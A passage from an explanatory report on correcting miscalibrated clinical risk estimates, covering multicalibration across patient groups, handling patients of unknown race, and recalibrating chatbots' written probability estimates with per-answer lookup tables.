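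For some diseases, group membership is a hard-to-replace predictor of risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering their predicted risk to match everyone else's would be a mistake, and so would basing the prediction on ancestry alone. Multicalibration would require the model to be accurate within both populations. They also point out that it can use groups defined by clinical features, which avoids singling people out by sensitive traits, something that is illegal in some contexts. But groups defined this way can't correct for a difference between two populations if nothing else in the patient record reflects it.

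A hospital that uses group-specific curves also needs a rule for patients whose group it doesn't know. These patients may need their own curve rather than the shared one, because patients of unknown race had by far the worst calibration in the SOFA-2 audit.

### Estimates that a chatbot writes out

The correction studies in this section used numerical outputs from trained classifiers, and none tested verbalized probabilities. Even the language models in *CURA* produced their risk estimates through added output layers.

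A hospital could in principle recalibrate written estimates in the same way. Because chatbots reuse a few round numbers, the correction could be a short table giving the observed death rate for each common answer. Unlike a Platt curve, the table would handle answers of 0% and 100%. But every patient who got the same answer would still get the same corrected risk. Separate tables for each group would fix the average error within each group. Multicalibration could also divide patients who got the same answer, such as 20%, by a bedside severity score.

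If the model or the prompt changed, the hospital would have to run the new version on data from past patients and refit the correction table. The data would need to include enough deaths in each group to tell whether the old correction still held.
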